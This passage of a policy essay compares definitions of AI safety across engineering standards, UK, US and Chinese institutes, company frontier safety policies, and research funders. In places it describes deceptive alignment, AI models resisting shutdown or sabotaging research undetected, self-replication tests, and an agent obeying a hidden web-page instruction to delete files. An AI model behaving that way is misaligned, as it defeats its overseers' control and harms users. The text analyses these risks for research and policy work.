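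Khlaaf and Myers West think this is particularly dangerous in defence, where faulty targeting software can kill civilians and contribute to a war. An official who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets established military standards, and approve it. General tests of a model's abilities are a poor substitute for those standards. For instance, they say Israeli forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. Mistakes in the transcripts or translations can pass into other systems that help choose targets. Lower standards may also spread to civilian uses, because armed forces and civilian industries borrow each other's standards.

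The criticism that thresholds are missing is strong. Barrett and colleagues give a threshold of 1 in 10,000 without explaining it, which suggests that even careful researchers struggle to supply one. The claim that new vocabulary weakens military standards has less support. Khlaaf and Myers West show that the terms have changed and that armed forces are adopting AI quickly, but haste or competition could explain the quick adoption without the change in terms. They also present existential risk as a pretext for faster adoption, but that hardly describes how MIRI or ControlAI use the idea.

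They are also reluctant to count the broad misuse of a model as a safety hazard. Engineers do not have one settled answer either. Guide 51 requires people who write standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour, and plenty of people will predictably ask a chatbot for something dangerous. Habli, however, would classify deliberate, malicious harm as a security matter.

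### Systems that act against their operators

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much AI safety research is already a kind of safety engineering. But they object that a definition based on engineering methods would exclude philosophers' work on goal-directed AI. They also argue that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents.

Guide 51 defines safety by the result, so it avoids the first objection, which applies to definitions based on methods. Anyone can identify a hazard, including a philosopher who shows that a system might have a reason to resist being switched off. Barrett and colleagues also applied their approach to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their conclusion gives conceptual work a place in engineering. When nobody can measure a system directly, they said, engineers may have to rely on structural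 and theoretical arguments, which still need a basis in fact.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) answer the second objection by adding hostile AI to the list of things that can go wrong. They treat deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals, as a "hazardous event", Guide 51's term for an event that can cause harm. In their outline of a safety case, they ask for evidence about deceptive alignment from development, deployment and later monitoring.

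They think AI companies rely too heavily on tests just before release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during a test. This matters especially for deceptive systems, which may behave well only during tests. Evidence about how developers trained a system would not depend on how it behaves in tests, although nobody yet knows which training decisions would reliably prevent deception.

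Barrett and colleagues point to a partial precedent, the employee who secretly works against an employer. Organisations cannot read their employees' minds, so they limit what any one person can do and check important work. The imaginary robot company does the same with its coding agent. It assumes the agent is misaligned, has the agent's code reviewed before use, and gives the robots physical limits that no software can override. A robot that cannot move fast enough to break someone's arm is safer whether the bad code came from a mistake or sabotage.

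Barrett and colleagues recognise that the comparison has limits, because an AI agent may have more opportunities than an employee and may use strategies no human would think of. Their safety case was also too incomplete to justify using the agent, and supported only a decision about whether to fund more work on the safeguards. Still, the safety case shows that engineers can plan for a system that works against them, at least when the system has a limited job and they can put barriers around it.

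A superintelligence would be much harder to fit into the method. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity and the risk would both seem infinite. They suggest the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company can stop once further improvements would cost grossly more than they were worth. But it is hard to call any cost disproportionate when the alternative is everyone's death. If nobody could reduce the risk to a level society would tolerate, an engineer following Guide 51 could not call the system safe, however useful it was. MIRI and ControlAI reach much the same conclusion about superintelligence without using the engineers' definition.

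## Governments: from AI safety to AI security

In November 2023 the British government gave its new AI Safety Institute a remit close to the all-harms definition, but only for the most advanced AI systems. The government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

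The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four things for the institute to test. The first was abilities that could help an attacker, such as knowledge of chemical weapons. The second was effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms and damage to democracy. The third was whether developers' safeguards could be broken, and the fourth was abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. The institute would not certify any system as safe, and it had no say over whether a company released one.

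### The British renaming

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, comes close to stating the security definition. It describes the institute's focus as serious risks "with security implications", and gives chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

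The same release ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Bias and disinformation had been testing priorities in 2023, but freedom of speech had not been listed by name. At the same conference on the same day, JD Vance, the American vice president, accused European governments of suppressing free speech. That may be why British ministers included the phrase, though they did not give it as a reason.

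The reasons they did give were national security and economic growth. They argued that protecting people from serious threats would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead businesses to adopt it faster. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he cited no survey. He also said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

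That last assurance is now in doubt. In July 2026 the UK government broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture department but does not mention the work on bias.

### How much the work changed

Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament ten days later that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). The institute's first published test results, from May 2024, partly support this. They covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, autonomous agents and the strength of safeguards, but not bias, which had been in the plan.

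The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, allows a fuller comparison with the founding paper.

| Subject | Plan of 2023 | Agenda of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber attacks | Tests of "dual-use capabilities" | Teams for cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Crime | Cyber crime, among the dual-use tests | A separate criminal misuse team |
| Loss of control | Tests of deception and self-copying | The same tests, plus teams for control and alignment |
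| Manipulation of users | One of several societal impacts | A team for human influence |
| Jobs and the economy | A worry in the minister's foreword | Part of a new programme on societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | A testing priority | Not listed |

Loss of control became more prominent after the renaming. One benchmark splits self-replication across the internet into 50 smaller tasks and measures how many a model can do. The control team builds imitations of AI companies' computer systems to test whether a model working inside them could steal secrets or sabotage research undetected. In a post about its plans, the alignment team described its subject as AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own and "are not under human control". The team started with ways to keep even superintelligent AI systems honest.

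Much of the other work also involves no enemy or criminal. The human influence team studies people's one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and planned to test whether taking a model's advice about health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. The societal resilience programme tracks overreliance on AI, changes in the labour market and the instability that many interacting AI agents could cause in financial markets.

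The institute's rule for choosing subjects helps explain the mixture. It gives priority to risks that could either cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse and a government body is well placed to help. Because a risk can qualify on either ground, the rule covers a wide range of subjects. The institute now officially uses the security definition, but in practice it works with one closer to the catastrophe definition, with some everyday crime added and bias removed.

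The institute's work in 2026 fits this description. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists seven examples of research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Criminal misuse, which was new in the 2025 announcement, is not among these examples, but the list is not exhaustive. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it also gives grants. In May 2026 it published a report on whether AI will become harder to oversee and announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers societal resilience as well as dangerous capabilities.

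Cyber attacks remain a large part of the work. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in one set of its cyber tests, the length of tasks leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. It also found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be one of the strongest models it had tested.

### The American centre

The United States made a sharper break. In May 2024 its AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a strategy covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that censorship and regulation had been used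 "under the guise of national security".

Under its new remit, the centre still tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also develops guidelines for securing AI systems and coordinates tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

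Other parts of the remit concern rivalry between countries. The centre compares American AI systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for back doors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This last task protects American companies from foreign governments, but has no obvious connection to reducing harm from AI.

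The remit does not mention loss of control. "Such as" leaves room for it, but "demonstrable" suggests otherwise, since nobody can demonstrate the most serious loss of control in advance. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The centre's five priorities, which NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) listed in March, support this view. They were spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI to sell abroad, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries.

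The centre has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that the government now prefers this term in official documents. The centre's page is now headed NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* and lists nearly the same tasks as before, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new term can mislead because MIRI and ControlAI use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, while the American government now uses it for commercial chatbots.

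The centre's work in practice is less clear. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research and whose staff reported to the White House. NIST's news list nevertheless includes two pieces of work under the centre's newest name. One is a draft guide, open for comment until February 2027, to measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone attempting a task. The other is a set of practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI. People worried about loss of control would count training incidents among their concerns, so the American working definition may also be a little wider than the remit.

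### The network of institutes

In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to members' evolving priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI, but officials gave no specific reason for dropping the word "safety".

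The new name has a practical advantage, because governments that disagree about which harms matter can still agree on how to run a test. The network finished its first guidance in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping proper logs. An evaluator could follow all of it when testing for racial bias or for skill with nerve agents. Singapore and Canada still call their own bodies AI safety institutes.

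### Accidents and adversaries

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for preventing harm from deliberate attacks. They compare this to sending a message, where safety means getting it through a noisy line intact and security means stopping an eavesdropper from reading or altering it.

Distinguishing accidental failures from deliberate attacks is useful because they need different tests. An engineer can estimate how often a component will fail by running it many times. But attackers study a system's defences and look for a way round them, so running a chatbot many times with ordinary users reveals little about what will happen when someone determined spends a week attacking it.

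Real cases often involve both safety and security. For example, an AI agent might read a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to delete the user's files, and obey it. The attack works only because the agent cannot tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, and that fault could also cause accidents. Lin and colleagues accept that a security breach can lead to a safety failure, and vice versa.

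Misuse is harder to classify as security, which in computing usually means protecting a system from attackers. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a virus, the danger is to the public, and the chatbot may be working perfectly. "AI security" can therefore mean defending AI systems or defending the public from people who misuse them, and the British institute does both.

Misaligned systems are the hardest to classify as a safety or a security problem. No person intends the harm they cause, which suggests safety, but a system that hides its aims and works round its restrictions behaves like an adversary, and its developers have to plan for it as one. The AI Security Institute warns that safeguards against misuse are not designed to resist deliberate subversion by the AI itself. Its control team borrows methods that security specialists developed against human intruders.

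The British renaming did not follow this distinction. Biased software and runaway AI both cause unintended harm, so both belong under safety as Lin and colleagues use the word, but the government dropped bias and kept runaway AI. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The choice seems to have depended on how grave ministers thought each risk was and how much a security ministry would care about it.

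### One word in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*, so translators have to choose the English word from context, and "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" can have the same name in Chinese. When a Chinese official speaks of AI *anquan*, an English reader may think of AI escaping human control or of state secrets, though the official may well mean both.

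The main official document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national committee on cyber security standards published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The first version divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased models, poor explanations and leaked data, and those that arise from its use. The second group includes fake news, crime, "information cocoons" that show people only what they already like, and help for non-experts seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework also covers the possibility that AI will one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans, and the risk that foreign export restrictions will cut off the chip supply. The 2025 revision gives more prominence to loss of control.

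This list is wider than either of the British institute's, and it includes both discrimination and human extinction with no sign of the dispute that divides English-speaking researchers. But some entries protect the state from its citizens. China's technical requirements for generative AI services set out 31 risks that a provider must test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", which includes incitement to subvert state power, followed by discrimination. A company following these rules would count an answer that criticised the Communist Party too sharply as a failure of *anquan*. Ministers in London and Washington, by contrast, presented the renaming of their institutes partly as a retreat from policing speech.

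Because Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, officials in Beijing could shift emphasis from one to the other without renaming anything. Foreign observers therefore have to look at what Chinese policies list under that word. The shared word does not by itself make a policy broad, since officials could have drawn up a narrow list under the same heading.

### The international documents and war

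The *International AI Safety Report 2026* began as a commission from the British government at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the expert group that writes it. The group summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations.

They sort risks from general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, in this report, are those that come from many people using AI rather than from a fault or an attacker, and the 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The 2025 edition was broader, with separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition dropped these to concentrate on newer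 risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. The experts kept the word "safety" but narrowed their subject in some of the same places as the British government.

The report has no chapter on war. One reason is that it covers general-purpose systems, while most autonomous weapons run on software built for a single job. That reason is getting weaker as armed forces start using chatbots, as the false report about a Chinese ship showed. Politics is probably another reason, since governments nominated an advisory panel for the report and few of them would welcome an international review of their own military plans. The report still covers some military dangers indirectly, because the attackers in its chapter on cyber attacks include states.

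The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is deliberately narrower and sets out priorities for technical research. It takes "safe" to mean trustworthy, reliable and secure, so it includes security in safety. It divides the work into three stages, in which researchers assess a system's risks, build it so that people can trust it, and monitor it after release so that someone can step in. These stages would apply to both a bank's chatbot and a superintelligence, so the scheme sets no minimum severity for the risks it covers.

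It has no section on war either. Arms control would be out of place in a list of technical problems, although the final stage does include research on making society more resilient. The planning committee also had members from Berkeley, MIT and Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they looked for problems on which rivals would gain by sharing what they learned, such as how to verify that a system works as specified. American and Chinese scientists could hardly expect permission to cooperate on military AI. Leaving it out made agreement possible, but it means the list doesn't cover one of the ways in which their two governments could do each other the most harm.

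### Whether security is the right job for a state

The best argument for the security definition is that a government can do some things nobody else can. Testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge that states keep secret, as the UK government pointed out in 2023. But a university can study bias in hiring software without a security clearance. If public money pays for only 100 or so specialists, it makes sense to assign them to work that outsiders cannot do.

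Security work has also survived changes of government. The Trump administration disliked "AI safety" but kept the tests for cyber attacks and dangerous weapons, and a British Labour government expanded an institute that a Conservative one had founded. Researchers concerned mainly with loss of control may have benefited from the British institute's new name, which made their work easier to defend politically without hindering it.

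The main criticism concerns what the institute's remit excludes. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the remit, and who warned that this could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed. Suppose a fraudster uses a cloned voice to take £2,000 from a pensioner, while a council's chatbot, built on an equally advanced model, misunderstands another pensioner's dialect and wrongly talks her out of claiming £2,000. Both pensioners lose the same amount, but while the institute's remit plainly covers the fraud, the chatbot's error looks like the kind of bias that ministers told it to leave alone.

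Kyle said other officials would handle bias. That is a reasonable division of labour if those officials exist and have the money and access to do it. The institute can test leading models before release through agreements with the companies, but a fairness team elsewhere in government may have to wait until the models are public. The institute could include a few bias tests in its pre-release testing with little extra work.

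A security body is also poorly placed to examine its own government's use of AI. The British institute works with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the intelligence agencies, and an interim director came from GCHQ, which intercepts communications. These links help it understand foreign hackers and terrorists, but they make it unlikely to criticise a British targeting system that kills the wrong people or police software that monitors too many people. Neither the British agenda nor the American remit assigns anyone to test whether the government's own use of AI could start a war.

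## What AI companies count as safety

AI companies call many kinds of work safety, but their definitions matter most when those definitions could delay a product. A frontier safety policy names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, or sometimes to keep training, without stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is the point at which an ability becomes that dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such policies and puts thresholds first among the features the policies share.

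The list of dangers for which a company sets thresholds is a good guide to its working definition of safety, because a threshold requires the company to decide whether a model is safe enough to go ahead. Companies may still assign staff and money to work on other dangers. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers many smaller harms, and Anthropic has rules for customers and a research programme on AI's effects on society.

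### Which dangers have thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it gives people with basic technical training significant help in making known types of chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

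The third threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how an AI company trains and tests later systems. The fourth concerns AI that automates research so thoroughly that it could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gives research on energy, robotics and weapons as examples, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research.

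The three "tracked categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI sets the threshold at "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It keeps a second list of dangers to study, which includes models that resist being shut down, models that undermine their own safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons.

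Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in 2026 after finding that it might have reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI must stop developing such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. Anthropic's policy allows the company to pause for any reason, but hacking skill alone would not cross any of the policy's thresholds.

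OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides safety work into three stages: containing a model during training; testing its alignment and monitoring it closely when staff use it; and protecting against misuse and misalignment once customers have it. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes extend OpenAI's idea of safety to more of a model's development and use, though the main dangers are familiar.

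Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, covers weapons, cyber attacks, automated AI research and misalignment. It also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. According to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*, this threshold applies to models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour when a lot is at stake.

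| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Threshold |
| Cyber attacks | No threshold | Tracked | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Threshold |
| Misalignment | Threshold | Research categories | Threshold, combined with AI research |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Handled outside the framework | Threshold |
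| War | Only through automated weapons research | No category | No category |
| Bias | Left to other policies and research | No category | No category |
| Concentration of power | Partly, through automated research | No category | No category |

Anthropic comes closest to treating concentration of power as a safety problem. It recommends that all developers of AI that can automate research stop insiders, including their own chief executives, from using a model to cause catastrophic harm. This would help if an executive secretly used a model to try to seize power, but it would do little about a company that became too powerful by selling a very good product.

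OpenAI wrote a second definition to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its duties under California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. The framework covers cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it counts as severe harm a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. If hackers used a model to attack a hospital network, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion of damage, the attack would be well above this threshold but well below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

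### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

The frameworks give little explanation of why a company is responsible for some dangers and not others. Google DeepMind discussed this at more length in its research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). In the plan, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or outperforms nearly all skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. The plan covers only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, and groups them into four areas by the kind of remedy they need.

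Google DeepMind defines misuse and structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe do, but splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes. In misalignment, the system does something harmful that it knows its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it the line needed repair.

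Dividing AI risks by cause is practical because each cause needs a different safeguard. A blackout has the same effect on a hospital whatever caused it, but an AI company would need to restrict access to its system to stop a hacker, monitor the system if it were misaligned, and test it more thoroughly to prevent an accidental error.

Google DeepMind's safety plan covers misuse and misalignment. It plans to address misuse by finding out which models have dangerous abilities, protecting those models from theft, and limiting and monitoring who uses the abilities. Its first step against misalignment is to train models to have the right goals, using AI to help people judge work they could not easily check alone. In case this training fails, it also plans to guard against a possibly hostile model by monitoring what the model does and limiting what it can access.

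Shah, Irpan and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect ordinary engineering to deal with most of them. Testing, backups and checks on important decisions already make disasters from human error rare. A developer can also release a system gradually and keep it away from the most dangerous jobs until it has proved reliable.

That argument is fair for a careful organisation, but customers are not always careful. The American military nearly acted on a mistake of this kind when a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. Under Google DeepMind's reasoning, whoever deploys the system has much of the responsibility for preventing such mistakes. A developer could at least refuse to sell to customers who won't do the checking.

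Google DeepMind's plan leaves out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new institution or social norm that a single developer cannot create. The company cannot write an arms control treaty, but it can decide how fast to release models and whether to supply armed forces. As a competitor, it also contributes to the pressure to move quickly. The argument is therefore a better reason to leave structural risks out of a technical research plan than out of company policy.

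### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Outsiders have tried to judge the companies by a wider definition. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Two domains, "Current Harms" (nine indicators) and "Existential Safety" (four), concern particular harms. The other four (risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, and information sharing) mostly concern how responsibly a company behaves.

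| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The ranking depends partly on what counts as safety. Meta came fourth overall, but the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms. On existential safety, six of the nine companies failed and the best grade was D+. The reviewers called the companies' attempts in that domain "entirely inadequate", and objected that methods for reading a model's internal workings or written reasoning could at best detect a problem, not prevent it.

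Anthropic's highest grade was a B+ for information sharing, the domain with the most indicators (ten). A company can therefore raise its overall grade quite a bit by disclosing dangers it has not reduced. Disclosure is useful because outsiders cannot check much without it, but a good overall grade does not mean that a company's models are safe.

The index also includes some military uses of AI, which none of the three companies' frameworks has a category for. The reviewers treated the industry's move into defence as an emerging current harm. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The company does limit the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

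The grades are averages of expert opinion, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. The panel included David Krueger and Stuart Russell, who are known for their concern about existential risk, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence. A panel of labour lawyers might well have graded the same evidence differently. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the companies disclosed that summer's break-ins by their models.

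### The charge of safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in AI ability as progress on safety. They also use it when they suspect that a company has defined safety to suit its products or avoid regulation. For example, a company that sells a persuasive chatbot has a reason to talk about the risk of engineered viruses instead of the risk of persuasion.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion gives the suspicion some support. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI dropped it from the 2025 version, relying instead on rules for how customers and models should behave and on investigations of misuse. It then included manipulation in the framework it wrote for regulators, because the European code requires companies to assess it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation in that framework exploratory and defines no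 levels of danger for it, though it defines three each for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control.

War is a less convincing example, because the companies probably did not leave it out to protect military sales. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A threshold for war would now be awkward for their defence business, but the first policies from Anthropic and OpenAI, both written in 2023 before those reversals, didn't have one either.

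The evidence is stronger that companies have weakened their promises about how they will handle the dangers on their lists. The institute found that the same four companies had diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic says it changed its pledge because a careful company that stopped alone would let the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

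Anthropic's argument could be right, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to keep selling. Anthropic kept much the same definition of catastrophe but weakened the promise attached to it, so anyone who compared only the lists of dangers would miss the change.

The evidence on whether companies are avoiding regulation is mixed. The institute says that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflict with those assurances. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, says that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These voluntary policies helped lawmakers, whatever the companies intended, but may also have encouraged them to concentrate on the dangers that companies had already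 chosen to address.

The companies' best defence is that a threshold has to be based on something measurable. OpenAI's framework, though not written as a reply to critics, lists five conditions for tracking a danger, and one is that tests can closely follow the potential for severe harm. The others are that there is a plausible path to the harm, and that the harm is severe, could not have been caused with older tools, and is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Without a test, a company could promise to stop at a dangerous level of "power concentration", but nobody could tell when that level had been reached.

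OpenAI similarly thinks that monitoring models after release is often a better safeguard against manipulation than testing them beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns. A paragraph praising a candidate looks much the same whether a voter asked for it once or a foreign agency ordered 10,000 versions, but monitoring would reveal the agency's pattern of use.

Some omissions have causes other than the difficulty of measurement. Researchers already have standard tests for some kinds of bias, so bias is missing from OpenAI's list mainly because of the high bar for severity. When a company considers a danger grave enough, it is evidently willing to set a threshold before it knows exactly how to measure it. Google DeepMind has set a threshold for manipulation, although manipulation is hard to measure. Anthropic keeps a threshold for automated AI research that it admits "has proven difficult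 to operationalize", and revised it in both April and July 2026.

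## How definitions are written into funding

A grant call can influence many more researchers than a company's safety policy, because the policy binds only the company that wrote it, while the call offers money to anyone who will work on the funder's problem. A call usually starts from a threat model, an account of how AI could do serious harm. The funder's staff turn the threat model into a list of eligible topics and give reviewers criteria for comparing proposals. Researchers who want the money have a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms, and sometimes to change the work itself.

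### Open Philanthropy's call for technical research

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and had substantially more available if it received enough good applications.

One of the two motivations in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* concerns AI agents about as capable as people. Such an agent might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, and could be well placed to achieve them if businesses, governments and armed forces had given it influence. Open Philanthropy thought the reasons for expecting this were "plausible (but not conclusive)". It pointed out that AI systems sometimes act to avoid being turned off, and that no developer had yet built a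 model that reliably followed its safety rules.

The call's other motivation is superintelligence. Many safety methods work only while the AI system cannot completely outwit the people using them, so Open Philanthropy also wanted methods that would still work on a system that could. Both motivations concern AI that escapes human control. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that advanced AI would bring other risks, but it based the call on the loss-of-control definition.

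The call lists 21 research areas in five clusters:

- finding inputs that make a model break its rules, and building better defences
- studying misbehaviour that current tests might miss
- examining the computations inside models
- developing theories that predict how a model will behave
- conceptual work and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence

Open Philanthropy put a star beside the eight areas it most wanted to fund, and six of those are in the first two clusters. It put a dagger beside three others to warn applicants that it would hold proposals in those areas to a high standard. Every project had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

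One of the three discouraged areas was conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and what to do about them. Open Philanthropy said these questions were extremely hard to reason about well. That is a fair reason for caution, but it meant that someone arguing that the threat model was mistaken faced a higher bar than someone who accepted it and ran an experiment. Open Philanthropy also put a dagger next to new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although they clearly fit the second motivation. The markings must therefore reflect something besides closeness to the threat model, perhaps how likely staff thought a proposal was to succeed.

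Open Philanthropy said that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It did not present the listed topics as the most important in AI safety, and it expected to fund some work outside them. The bias is understandable, since evaluators who don't know a subject may struggle to tell a good proposal from a bad one. But it can also sustain itself, because grants in a familiar area train more people in that area, and some of them may later advise funders.

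The list is also a little broader than the motivations. One area, which has no star or dagger, is making models forget dangerous knowledge, such as virology. That would help protect against a terrorist using an obedient chatbot as well as against an AI system with its own goals.

Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and Open Philanthropy warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to the two motivations. Suppose a statistician has a method for estimating how often a translation program drops the word "not", and the same method might estimate how often an AI agent would take a forbidden action. She would be wise to start her summary with the agent, and if she won a grant she would have to run experiments on agents. This would not be dishonest, since the funder wants to attract people with useful methods from other subjects, but the definition would have changed what she studied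 as well as how she described it.

### Schmidt Sciences and smaller failures

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also bases its call for proposals on misalignment. For 2026 it offered grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to $5 million or more, each lasting one to three years.

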